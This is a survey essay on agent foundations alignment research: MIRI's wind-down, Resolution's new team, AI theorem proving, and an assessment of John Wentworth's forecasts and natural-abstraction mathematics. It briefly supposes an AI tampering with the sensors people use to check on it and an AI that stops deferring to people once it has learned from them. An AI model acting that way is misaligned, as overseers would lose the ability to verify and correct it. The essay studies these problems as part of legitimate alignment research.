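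In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Demski says that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that the discussions leading up to this had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He had no grant yet and asked readers to support him directly. He intended to continue roughly the same research, as people inside and outside MIRI had advised.

His main subject was still tiling, which he treated as a problem of trust. An AI that can modify itself will keep its safe properties only if it has grounds to trust its successor, and people who want to rely on an AI likewise need grounds to trust it. He still thought confusion about basic concepts such as human values was the bottleneck in AI safety. So he agreed with MIRI about how much was missing, but did not see that as a reason to stop.

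Demski also contradicted Soares's prediction that secrecy would speed up research. His impression was that it had slowed research significantly, because private work gets less feedback. Highly secretive work had left him feeling somewhat burned out, and he had never understood what was supposed to happen if MIRI came up with something good enough.

A MIRI employee answering questions about MIRI's 2025 fundraiser said, as a personal opinion, that the team had been an obviously good idea at the time. Eisenstat, who did this kind of work, seems to have stayed when others left in 2024. A copy of MIRI's staff page on the Longterm Wiki still listed Eisenstat under research in spring 2026.

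Several of the group were working together again that summer at Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026, initially as Sequent, to look for principled reasons to trust AI systems before anyone builds a superintelligence. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen lists the team's members as himself, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. The team is working on what concepts are, on trust and legitimacy, and on better foundations for game theory, and Gillen recommends *Embedded Agency* as the best explanation of why.

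Gillen agrees almost entirely with the pessimists. He thinks the team's work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally ranks efforts to delay it above technical research. He still sees value in continuing to work on the problem bit by bit. He also defends curiosity as a motive, arguing that researchers who think only about the danger easily drift away from the deep confusions that someone will eventually have to resolve.

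Resolution has far more money than MIRI ever had. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in firm support and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) covers the whole organisation, and most of Resolution's research is not on agent foundations, so the grant isn't a reversal of the funder's earlier doubts about that work.

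### AI systems that prove theorems

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, declared that AI can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. Terence Tao (2026) published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Two months later, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, for over a century the most famous open question about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026, *AI #196*) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

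If agent foundations is mathematics, these systems should shorten the work. Resolution was founded partly on that hope. In its launch announcement, it cites AI's recent disproof of a Paul Erdős conjecture about distances between points, and says now is a good time to bet on automating theory and experiments together. Its founders argue that theory also helps with automation, because proofs are a good way to tell real progress from apparent progress when machines produce far more research than people can read.

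But the founders add that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models are much worse than the best human researchers at the judgement this takes. They are "not confident that automation will work in time". Models make mistakes, and mistakes in deciding what to study are very hard to catch. The founders also say that no existing alignment theory nonprofit has yet affected how the most advanced systems work.

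Logical induction is a good example of the difficulty. Even a perfect theorem prover could not have helped until MIRI's researchers had the idea of a market that no trader can exploit, because there was no formal statement for it to prove.

Many of the remaining problems lack an idea of that kind. One contributor to *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* thinks most of them are either badly defined or intractable, and a working mathematician agreed. The contributor's example of a badly defined problem is the counterlogical, a claim about what would follow if some mathematical truth were false. The program choosing between five and ten dollars needs something like a counterlogical to work out what would happen if it took the bill it provably won't take. No such situation exists, so researchers can't test a definition against cases. They first have to decide, by philosophical argument, what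 properties counterlogicals should have.

Other problems are well defined but intractable. Tiling, for instance, involves proving things about arbitrary programs, which are so varied that little can be proved about all of them. Stronger provers might help more here, but they can't prove a statement that has no proof.

Benson-Tilsen goes further and doubts that directing new people to the parts of the problem that matter would be useful, because few are willing to stay with an unresolved question for years. He would prefer mathematicians to work on making people more intelligent. Others in the discussion were more hopeful. One thought people's control over AI would depend on a mathematical theory of mind, and wanted every available mathematician working on it.

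Theorists had mixed results with language models. In *AI for agent foundations etc*, an exchange from March 2026, a researcher who appears to be Wentworth says that he and his colleague David Lorell gave the models problems almost daily. He found them good at finding known results, and occasionally they combined several of these to complete a dense but conceptually simple proof. On anything new they were almost always useless, producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together. The exchange took place eight months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so his account may already understate what the models can do. A few months after the exchange, Gillen wrote that it wasn't clear to him how much AI would help his team, but that it was worth trying.

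How much AI can help depends heavily on how much of the work is proving things. Suppose AI reduces the time spent on proofs to nothing for the researchers who have 17 years of work left and 5 years to do it in. If proofs are half the work, 8.5 years remain and they still finish late. They finish in time only if proofs make up at least 12 of the 17 years, or about 71%. Nobody has published an estimate of the real share, though the theorists who stress definitions evidently think it is low.

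Hiring more people or running more copies of an AI may not be enough for alignment theory to catch up. Soares argued in 2022 that alignment depends more than AI development does on ideas that must be developed in sequence, so ten times as many researchers couldn't do ten years of thinking in one year. AI could also shorten each step, but only if it were good at the conceptual work.

Before joining Resolution, Gillen worried that its work on automating research could improve AI in general and leave less time for theory. But his best guess is that Resolution will only make better use of abilities AI already has.

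## John Wentworth's dated forecasts and how they came out

In December 2021, a month after Yudkowsky publicly called the outlook for alignment grim, Wentworth gave his own research better than even odds of solving the problem in time. *The Plan* proposes first clearing up the basic confusions about agents, then building an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them, all before anyone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI as generally capable as people). His median estimate was that AGI was 10 to 15 years away, which he described as a gut feeling.

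Many of Wentworth's forecasts came with a date, unlike MIRI's grades. He added more in *The Plan − 2022 Update* and again at the end of 2024. His other yearly reports, *The Plan − 2023 Version* and *The Plan − 2025 Update*, give no new odds of success or dates for his progress.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | What Wentworth wrote later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than 50% odds that the plan works in time | Dec 2021 | Before AGI | Open | 2022: slightly more optimistic. 2024: definitely below 50% |
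| AGI in 10–15 years (median) | Dec 2021 | 2031–2036 | Open | 2024: either about 10 years or 2–3 |
| A workable paradigm in about 5 years | Dec 2021 | Dec 2026 | Very probably missed | 2024: had largely given up on the wider field |
| Abstraction algorithms ready to demonstrate | Dec 2021 | Mid-2022 | Missed | 2022: "basically didn't happen" |
| Core concepts worked out in about 3 years | Dec 2021, disclosed Dec 2022 | Dec 2024 | Missed | 2025: one foothold found, the next unknown |
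| Theory working in practice after about 5 more years | Dec 2021, disclosed Dec 2022 | Dec 2029 | Open | 2024: needed to be 3–4 times more productive |
| 40%: the field converges on decoding networks' internal language | Dec 2022 | Dec 2023 to Dec 2024 | Did not happen | 2024: most of the field works on the wrong problems |
| An AI winter is likely, if reasoning models are overrated | Dec 2024 | Around the end of 2025 | No winter | 2025: not mentioned |

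The dates for five of these forecasts have passed, and none came true. Two of the misses count less against Wentworth, because he gave one event only a 40% chance and his prediction of an AI winter was conditional. But all the errors were in the direction that favoured his plan, since he was too optimistic about his own theory and expected a slump in AI that would have given him more time.

### Why he expected to outpace MIRI

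Wentworth knew that his forecasts looked odd next to MIRI's record, and in *The Plan* he asked why he should make progress so much faster. He answered that MIRI had been asking slightly the wrong questions. Its researchers wanted to design an AI with particular properties, such as goals that survive when the AI modifies itself, whereas he wanted to understand agents of every kind, including bacteria, cats, companies and markets. He argued that nobody trying to work out how a bacterium makes decisions would start with programs that search for proofs about their own actions, as MIRI's decision theorists had.

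Wentworth also thought MIRI framed good questions unhelpfully. He saw the tiling problem as a first model of evolution. Once researchers can describe an agent that copies itself exactly, they can add small copying errors (mutations) and compare the result with how real organisms evolve. MIRI instead asked how one proof system can prove things about the next, a question that suits an AI that must keep its guarantees but has no counterpart in nature to check against. Wentworth expected the more general theory to be easier to find because biology, economics and machine learning all provide data for it.

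His other reason was that the lack of a theory of abstraction seemed to block progress on many of the other problems. A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world, such as "tree", that many different minds would converge on using as a concept. Without a theory of abstraction, nobody can say for certain whether a neural network contains an agent, because nobody knows the right way to divide the network into parts. He expected such a theory to also help him make progress on problems he hadn't thought of yet.

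Wentworth softened the criticism by calling MIRI the best organisation at this sort of work and saying that its researchers had been moving towards his view since *Embedded Agency*. He was harsher about MIRI's old results on corrigibility, which he reread and found unimpressive. In the 2022 update, he wrote that people had tried a few hacks and the hacks hadn't worked. He saw only one real barrier, which was that an AI that defers to people because it is unsure what they want will stop deferring once it has learned all it can from them. He thought there were probably ways around this, so, like Christiano, he took MIRI's failure as only weak evidence that the problem is unsolvable.

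Wentworth made slow progress on his own roadmap. After abstraction he meant to prove "selection theorems", results about which structures evolution and training tend to produce. These would explain, for example, why organisms and trained networks are so often modular. He expected them to get him most of the way to his goal. By 2023 he was leaving much of this work to researchers in singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn. Tiling and corrigibility were on a list of problems to address after a "grand theorem" that he had yet to prove. At the end of 2025 his main subject was still abstraction. So the evolutionary version of tiling, his best example of how he would outdo MIRI, remained mostly an idea.

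MIRI's programme and Wentworth's took roughly the same time to produce their best results. MIRI's researchers published logical induction less than two years after their agenda. Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell had natural latents, their formal version of natural abstractions, about two years after *The Plan*. Both programmes were then slow to produce another result of that size. Matching MIRI's pace with far fewer people is impressive, but Wentworth's odds depended on going much faster.

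### The missed demonstration and the eight-year estimate

Wentworth expected, or at least hoped, to have efficient algorithms for extracting natural abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. Engineers would then use them for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, while he moved on to other problems. In December 2022 he reported that he had missed the target. He had run a few experiments, with mixed results, but had spent most of his time on other things, including conferences, workshops, training new researchers and writing introductory material. He called it a mistake to have accepted almost every invitation, and planned to decline most of them in future and hand over most of the training.

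This self-assessment is useful to outsiders because Wentworth named a product and a date in advance, admitted that his forecast had missed, explained why, and changed how he spent his time.

In the same update he disclosed a more ambitious estimate he had made privately a year earlier. He had guessed that the plan would take about eight years, with three for the core concepts and five for crossing the theory-practice gap, which means getting a theory to do something useful on a real system. The two efforts would overlap, with more of the theory coming first. On this schedule he would finish around the end of 2029, two to seven years before his median date for AGI. His public odds were lower than this margin suggests because he allowed for nasty surprises.

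Wentworth judged that the first year had gone as he had privately estimated, or slightly better. But he had made the estimate by extrapolating from his sense of how fast the work was going, and he used the same sense to judge the year. He also told readers about the estimate only when he reported how he thought it had turned out, as Soares had done with his expectations for 2015.

Wentworth said that theory had gone faster than he expected and practice slightly slower, which could mean that the theory was becoming disconnected from reality. The difference was still too small to worry him much. When a reader reminded him of this two years later, he replied that practice had since been about as hard as he expected.

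His overall estimate had nonetheless become much worse. In 2024, he and Lorell estimated that they would have to be three to four times more productive to feel basically on track. Wentworth credited Lorell with roughly tripling his productivity, so the pair would have needed to work at 9 to 12 times his solo pace. He thought a further three- to fourfold gain was plausible, especially if they could get regular feedback from experiments.

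Wentworth didn't say what date they wanted to be on track for. If it was about ten years away, as in the longer of his two scenarios for AGI, the remaining work would have taken 30 to 40 years at their 2024 pace. At the end of 2022 he had estimated seven years. But he had been counting on other researchers to do a large share of the work, and by 2024 he expected to have to do more of it himself, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the theory had become four or five times harder.

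He added that the news was less dire than it sounded, because he and Lorell had achieved far more than he would have expected in 2020 from two people. That may be true, but here he is judging their progress against an unpublished expectation from 2020 instead of the forecasts he published in 2021.

### A reader compares his progress with his estimates

A reader made a similar comparison in a comment on the 2025 update. The reader cited the three-to-fourfold shortfall and told Wentworth that he didn't seem to be making much progress relative to how close he believed he was. The reader also said they had not followed the work in detail since the summer of 2024.

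The reader blamed Wentworth's method, drawing on Francis Bacon's advice that science should move from particular cases to modest generalisations and only then to the most general laws. In the reader's view, Wentworth goes straight from a few examples to a theory of all abstraction. The theory then conflates different things, such as a particular tree and the general concept "tree", which linguists who study meaning distinguish from the start. The reader recommended studying individual words in detail first.

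Another commenter agreed but was harsher, guessing that at least 10,000 people in history had added as much to the understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell. They compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas. The first reader thought this was much too harsh and ranked Wentworth third among all thinkers on the philosophy of alignment.

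Wentworth doesn't appear to have answered the comparison. He could have replied that physics often did find simple general laws behind varied phenomena, and that he tests his mathematics on ordinary physical systems. But that would address only the complaint about method, not the shortfall, which comes from his own estimate. The 2025 update doesn't say whether he and Lorell had made up any of it.

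### The five-year forecast of a paradigm

In 2021, Wentworth described alignment as preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers didn't yet know which questions to ask or which tools to use. Most of his optimism rested on a forecast that the field would have a general roadmap and set of tools within about five years, after which progress would speed up. He added that, at the very least, he expected to have a workable paradigm himself, though whether anyone else would adopt it was "a more open question".

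He also described what a paradigm might look like. He thought it reasonably likely to come through an instrument that efficiently extracts all the natural abstractions from a trained network or a simulated environment. Researchers could then measure whether a network has a concept of a tree or of human values, on a scale that works for many kinds of system. He compared this to the arrival of the thermometer in the study of heat. He thought other routes were possible, but that all of them would let researchers investigate such questions through reliable experiments.

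Wentworth had no such instrument four years later. At the end of 2025 he called natural latents a major foothold, described the search for the next one as "wide open, very exploratory", and listed the obstacles it would have to overcome. He had one tool and a better idea of which questions to ask, but no roadmap. On the weaker reading, the forecast has very probably failed, unless he made a breakthrough in 2026. He did say "about" five years, but an extra year or two would help only if he were close, which is hard to claim without knowing what the next step looks like.

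Wentworth conceded defeat two years early on the stronger reading of his forecast, which requires others to adopt the paradigm. At the end of 2024, he had largely given up hope that the field would soon become paradigmatic, so his odds of success fell below 50%.

Wentworth was much more hopeful in December 2022. By his account, he, Christiano and Garrabrant had all arrived at roughly the same problem, how to match an AI's internal concepts to things in the world. Interpretability researchers seemed to him to be approaching it through experiments. He gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the alignment field would work mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks. He also expected more proposals for reading and rewriting an AI's goals directly, and fewer complicated training schemes.

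Wentworth didn't specify in the forecast how to measure what a field mainly works on, so a generous grader could count the growth of interpretability in its favour. He didn't grade it that way. In the 2023 version, he complained that interpretability researchers kept choosing their own units of analysis, such as single neurons, instead of discovering which units the network uses. By the end of 2024, he also thought the field's focus on language models was a mistake. He wanted researchers to start with networks that handle images, since text is already a human description of the world. Alignment researchers as a whole were still working on many different things, including AI debate, human oversight and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

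Wentworth gave the forecast only a 40% chance, so the miss doesn't reflect badly on him. He is easier to fault for how he used the forecast. In 2022 he wrote that if the convergence continued, the paradigm was coming together somewhat faster than expected, and he called this probably the most important update of the year. Yet by his own estimate, the field was more likely than not to miss the schedule.

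The field could hardly have adopted ideas that Wentworth hadn't published, which explains part of the failure more simply than his own explanation does. He said in 2022 that his work on natural abstractions needed a write-up. Gretta Duleba, who had managed MIRI's communications team, began working on them with him full-time in January 2026. Duleba (2026), in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, reports that he has many ideas that he has never properly written down or explained. A few hours of his explanations give her about a week of material to study, and one of her tasks for the year was to write the ideas up.

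### The postmortem of December 2024

Wentworth gave his own explanation in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). It opens with an old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers do the same, working on easy problems when they should work on ones that could decide whether humanity survives. He takes this as given, refers doubters to earlier essays (including Soares's review of research plans), and apologises to the researchers for being unfair to them.

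He explains the pattern partly by selection. Suppose Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on having AIs debate each other, and gets small but tangible results. Bob feels he is making progress and funders can see his output, so he stays. If this happens across a field, most of the people who remain are working on easy problems. Wentworth thinks AI companies select among ideas in a similar way, because a chief executive who wants to build AGI first will favour whichever safety thinker's views are easiest to reconcile with racing.

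He also thinks individual researchers turn away from hard problems. His third character, Carol, studies Alice's problem and realises that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies this, for instance by saying that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problem.

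Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people who can see a way into the hard problems. He blames the effective altruism movement's university groups for supplying ordinary science undergraduates, when he thinks the work needs roughly the skill of a postdoctoral physicist. He cares less about credentials, as he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He would also keep recruits mostly apart from the existing field so that it doesn't draw them towards easier work.

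In 2022 Wentworth wrote that MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, could be scaled up, and that his version of it saved participants at least three years of pursuing bad ideas. By 2024 he had reversed his view and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study.

The selection argument persuasively explains why a field fills up with tractable work, but it doesn't show that the work is useless. Wentworth concedes that the argument would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. The argument about flinching is weaker. Carol's reasons are rationalisations only if her research doesn't help, which Wentworth doesn't argue here. A researcher with a good reason for choosing an easier problem would look just like Carol.

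Forum members who later reviewed the postmortem disagreed about its value. One objected that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is sensible prioritisation, and that he was wrong about checkable facts such as the technical background of people at MATS. The same reviewer cited the researcher Leo Gao's remark that in many fields most work is poor but a few people do good work anyway, so the field can still succeed. A more favourable reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but thought researchers can also do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming at the whole problem.

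Theorists were divided too. The negative reviewer noted that Kosoy liked the postmortem while Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel did not. Oldenziel, who had helped organise ILIAD, the theory conference that Wentworth held up as a model, called the dismissal of mainstream research unfair and warned that antagonising people would make it harder to win support for theory. He also thought that in many possible futures theory arrives too late and the mainstream methods work. He quoted a colleague, Adam Shai, who said that building something that works helps researchers check that they aren't fooling themselves, as well as convince others.

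Another reader said the streetlight charge fits theorists, because they can produce elegant mathematics about toy models without ever learning whether it applies to real AI. This reader also doubted that physicists would do better in alignment. Physicists may have succeeded in their own field less because of talent than because experiments eliminated wrong theories, and they still argue over string theory, where such experiments are lacking. The objection is serious for Wentworth because he has no instrument yet for measuring abstractions. He agrees that feedback matters, which is why he wanted his theory to lead to a product.

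Some people defended Wentworth's priorities without adopting his tone. They argued that mainstream safety research already has many people, so an additional researcher contributes more by working on the foundations, and that the outlook is poor without progress there. This seems to be the best case for what Wentworth wants, and it doesn't require any theory of other researchers' psychology.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, agrees with Wentworth that new concepts are essential, but puts more of the blame on the field's early thinkers. As *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* summarises his view, their biggest mistake was failing to recognise that science advances by developing new concepts that link up into a new way of seeing the subject. He thinks this helps explain why machine learning's ideas attracted more recruits than alignment's.

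### The AI winter that did not come

At the end of 2024, Wentworth gave two timelines, depending on how capable OpenAI's o1 and o3, models that reason at length before they answer, turned out to be. If such models, perhaps with one more generation of improvement, could improve themselves across a broad range of abilities, he expected them to do so within two to three years. His median guess was that they could not and that the excitement about them was very overblown. In that case, he thought AGI was about ten years away and an AI winter, a collapse of interest and investment, was likely within a year or so.

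No winter came. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI systems can now often complete huge software engineering tasks if the results are easy to check. Strictly, the absence of a winter doesn't refute a conditional forecast. It does make the condition less likely. Suppose Wentworth gave a 60% chance that the excitement was overblown, and a 60% chance of a winter if it was, with no chance of one otherwise. The chance of no winter was then 24% with overblown excitement and 40% without it. After a year with no winter, the probability that the excitement was overblown falls to

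$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4} = 37.5\%.$$

The figures are only illustrative, but any similar ones would move him towards the shorter scenario.

Three years before making this forecast, Wentworth wrote in *The Plan* that another AI winter would not surprise him, given his view of AI, but that the thinking behind such predictions had done badly over the previous few years.

A reader of the 2025 update asked how Wentworth's timelines had changed and suggested a middle scenario, in which progress continues but broad self-improvement is still about five years away. Wentworth's two scenarios left little room for this, though it would fit what has happened. There has been no AI winter, and no AI has yet fully taken over its own development.

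### When to change strategy

Wentworth's timelines affect his research mainly through a rule he stated in 2021, that he would not change strategy much until AGI was around 18 to 24 months away. Before that point, he thought even partial progress on basic understanding would be worth more than anything else he could do. After it, he would put together the best system that current understanding allowed. He expected this to take less than a year and added the remaining months as a safety margin. The 2023 version repeats the rule in the same words.

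The rule is unusually clear for this field, but it doesn't specify how probable a short timeline has to be. In the shorter of Wentworth's 2024 scenarios, self-improving AI would arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027, so the time to change strategy would fall between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2026. In the longer scenario, that time was years away. Wentworth thought the longer scenario more likely and carried on. That follows from the rule if only the median counts, but someone worried about a substantial minority chance of the shorter scenario would have started preparing.

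Outside estimates have since made this choice harder. Redwood Research puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. That date is about 25 months away, barely outside Wentworth's window. Christiano estimates a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, which is well inside it. Neither estimate puts the median within the window, so Wentworth could still follow his rule without changing anything. In 2023 he said that ideally someone should always be working on an emergency version, but he didn't take on the job himself.

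In the 2025 update, Wentworth and Lorell replace the number with a plan to stay on foundations "until very late in the game". If time is short, they expect to hand some research to AI, but they think people will still have to tell real progress from convincing nonsense, and will be limited by how well they understand alignment. Wentworth illustrated the difficulty in 2023 with a comedy sketch, arguing that a better expert won't help a client who doesn't know what to ask for. In the sketch, a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them drawn in green ink.

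Wentworth may see no conflict between this argument and his old rule, since "very late" may still mean 18 to 24 months and he made the argument alongside the rule in 2023. But the argument weakens the rule. If human understanding remains the bottleneck even while AIs do the research, he has less reason to stop working on it at any point, and an outsider can no longer say when he should have switched.

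Wentworth's method of planning also makes him less likely to switch. He treats a plan as a prediction of how things might go, and looks for obstacles that would block many different plans. He compares this to the position of an engineer in 1940 who wants to build an amplifier without vacuum tubes. The engineer can't know which design will succeed, but will need quick prototypes and good measurements for any of them. When Wentworth broadened his goal in 2022 from learning human values to whichever aims an AI's own concepts can express, his daily work didn't change, because he still needed to understand abstraction. This protects the research from changes in fashion, but it also means that a failed forecast rarely gives him a reason to do anything different.

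In 2021 Wentworth said that if AGI turned out to be two years away, he would spend a few months making his abstraction algorithms efficient and then apply them to interpretability. He expected those algorithms to be ready to demonstrate by the middle of 2022. This emergency plan would now have less to work with than he assumed.

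## The practical tests Wentworth set for his theory

Wentworth holds that if a theory of agents fails on real systems, its author is still confused about agents, however good the proofs look. This is a stricter test than MIRI's researchers set for logical induction, which only had to work in principle. Wentworth wanted to build something that people would use, so that he could learn from their reactions where his theory was wrong. Since 2022 he has reported trying the theory on a simulated world, on two image-generating networks and on fluid mechanics. Only the least demanding of these attempts went well.

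### Concepts that any mind would use

John Wentworth's usual example of a natural abstraction is the energy of a gas. Molecules in a box collide constantly, and each collision multiplies whatever uncertainty an observer has about their velocities. Even a superintelligence would start with some uncertainty, so almost everything it knew about individual molecules would soon be useless for prediction. Collisions can't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size of the box, so those quantities remain useful. According to Wentworth's 2025 update, a human, an alien and a superintelligence would therefore all summarise the gas with the same few numbers, a result that hardly depends on how their minds work.

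Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at MIRI, describes a plateau in this example. Learning physics helps an observer predict a molecule's velocity up to a point. After that, extra intelligence doesn't help unless the observer has enough knowledge and computing power to simulate every molecule exactly.

Wentworth's larger claim is that ordinary concepts work in a similar way. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview, he says that different minds converge on the same abstractions, that these are mostly the ones humans use, and that they come from information that still matters far away. His favourite evidence is that a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are astronomically many ways to sort pictures into two groups, so the baby must already have a strong sense of which groups deserve a word.

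If the claim is true, researchers might be able to find human concepts inside a neural network and use them to specify the AI's goals. But concepts like "tree" and "window" are far more complicated than energy, and no physical law conserves trees or windows. Most of the mathematics is an attempt to broaden the idea of a conserved quantity enough to include such concepts.

### The Telephone Theorem

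*The Telephone Theorem*, which Wentworth posted in 2021, treats the physical world as a long game of telephone, the party game in which players whisper a message along a line. In the game, the words usually come out scrambled, though the length of the message may survive. In the physical world, if a thermometer stands some distance from a toaster, for example, each layer of air between them passes information to the next.

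Let $M_0$ be the original message and $M_n$ the version after $n$ steps, where each version depends only on the one before. The mutual information $I(M_0;M_n)$ measures how much the later version reveals about the original. Passing a message on can't increase this amount, and it can't fall below zero:

$$I(M_0;M_1) \ge I(M_0;M_2) \ge I(M_0;M_3) \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

It must therefore approach a limit, and near that limit each step loses almost nothing. Wentworth then shows that information can pass through a step intact only if some quantity has the same value on both sides of it, so that $f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})$. In the gas, that quantity is the energy. Any information that such quantities don't carry eventually disappears.

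The quantity doesn't have to be obvious at any single step. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. After many generations, a single piece is a poor guide to the original length, but the average of its generation is still a fair one, because the variance of its error never exceeds

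$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{4} + \frac{\sigma^2}{8} + \dots = \sigma^2.$$

One reader called the mathematics "pretty tautological". A suitable quantity always exists, namely the probabilities that someone who sees $M_n$ should assign to each possible $M_0$. The theorem proves that these probabilities stop changing, which follows almost directly from the fact that information can't keep shrinking forever. It doesn't prove that they will reduce to a few numbers, such as a temperature and a volume, which a theory of concepts requires.

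### The reviews of 2023

Two detailed reviews of Wentworth's mathematics came out in March 2023. Soares wrote one after questioning Wentworth during about 36 hours of delayed air travel and then at length online. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote the other, checking their understanding with Wentworth and showing him a draft. All four reviewers liked the goal, but Soares found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked closely.

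His main complaint was about a later theorem, which defines abstractions by the information that survives repeated erasure. The procedure repeatedly picks one variable at random from a collection, erases it, and redraws it using only what the others imply. Any information that survives must be recorded in more than one place. Wentworth claimed that once someone knows this information, nothing else they know about the system helps them predict variables far enough along an infinite list.

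Soares found that the list does have to be infinite. He also constructed a case in which the results for larger and larger finite systems don't approach the result for the infinite one. Physicists often use formulas that work well for finite systems and break down at infinity, but this theorem had the opposite problem. Soares couldn't use it to learn about the concept of a window, as he had hoped, because there are only finitely many windows.

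Soares raised a different objection to a result Wentworth used to argue that abstractions are easy to compute with. For some probability distributions, a few totals contain all the information the data can provide about an unknown. For instance, the number of heads in a series of coin flips provides as much information about the coin's bias as the full sequence. Wentworth's result says that if such a short summary exists for a large, loosely connected system, most of the system has a simple mathematical form. He replied that the existence of the summary was what needed explaining. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap" and that he had not been paying enough attention to it.

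Soares also found an error in a claim about markets that Wentworth had used to argue that they model intelligence better than single agents do. Suppose a stranger offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and then one in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1. Alice blocks the first deal and Bob blocks the second, so the market passes up a certain gain of $2 each. Soares pointed out that sensible traders would accept both deals, or agree beforehand to share the proceeds. He had to explain this several times, but Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation.

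Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out full proofs of the Telephone Theorem and of the result about short summaries, which nobody had done in the year and a half since Wentworth posted them. Both theorems held up, apart from some technical conditions still to be settled for the second. But the reviewers disagreed with Wentworth's statement that the core theory was "80% nailed down", and they described three large gaps in it:

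- Information theory ignores how hard information is to use. A good cipher preserves every bit of a message, yet nobody without the key can read it. Two minds could therefore hold the same information in forms that neither could translate.
- The answer depends on how one describes the system. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a wall. The position of either one reveals which side, so this fact is recorded twice. If a physicist instead describes the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, only the centre of mass reveals the side, and the duplication is gone.
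- The theorems are about infinite distances, but useful concepts work at moderate ones. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing nearby and to nobody in another galaxy.

Wentworth accepted the first and third points and said he was already working on both. On the second, he argued that physics provides a preferred description, because things directly affect only what is near them. A physicist who commented on the review gave this some support, saying that his field, which studies how quantum systems leave many copies of the same information in their surroundings, has the same difficulty and that several researchers there also rely on location to resolve it. Jenner wasn't persuaded, since a centre of mass seems a reasonable thing for a mind to keep track of.

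Wentworth also admitted that he had been "a bit overexcited" when he wrote that the existence of short summaries at long distances was basically proven. Jenner later recalled that he and Wentworth had hardly seemed to disagree when they talked directly, but he still found Wentworth's writing about the agenda far more optimistic than his own view.

### Natural latents

By the end of 2023, Wentworth and Lorell had a new version of the theory that deals with the problem of infinity. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, set it out as a paper. A latent is a variable that someone uses to explain what they observe without observing it directly, like the bias of a coin. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observable parts of the world. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if the parts are independent given $\Lambda$ and if either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. In practice both conditions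 hold only approximately, to within some small number of bits $\epsilon$:

$$I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon.$$

The first expression measures how much one part still reveals about the other to someone who knows $\Lambda$. The other two measure how uncertain someone remains about $\Lambda$ after seeing only one part.

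Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. To a person who knows the bias, the first batch reveals nothing about the second, so the first condition holds exactly. Someone who doesn't know it can estimate it from either batch. If the coin lands heads with probability $p$, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{1000}} \le \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{1000}} \approx 0.016.$$

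The two batches will therefore nearly always give estimates within about 0.05 of each other. A single flip gives very little information about the bias, so the example works only because the flips come in large batches. The bias also has to be rounded, since no finite number of flips can determine every digit of it. Coarser rounding makes the latent easier to recover, but then the batches are no longer quite independent given the rounded bias. Someone told only that the bias is "about 0.6" could still use the first batch to judge whether 0.58 or 0.62 is more likely, and so improve their forecast for the second.

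By the main theorem, a latent that makes the parts independent determines any other latent that can be worked out from each part alone. The parts share information only through the first latent, so anything that can be learned from each of them must already be in it. If the first latent meets its condition to within $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and the second meets its own to within $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, the uncertainty left about the second once the first is known is at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$.

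Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with the question of whether a batch of coin flips came up mostly heads. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who has seen only the other batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the answer. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the guarantee is correct but loose.

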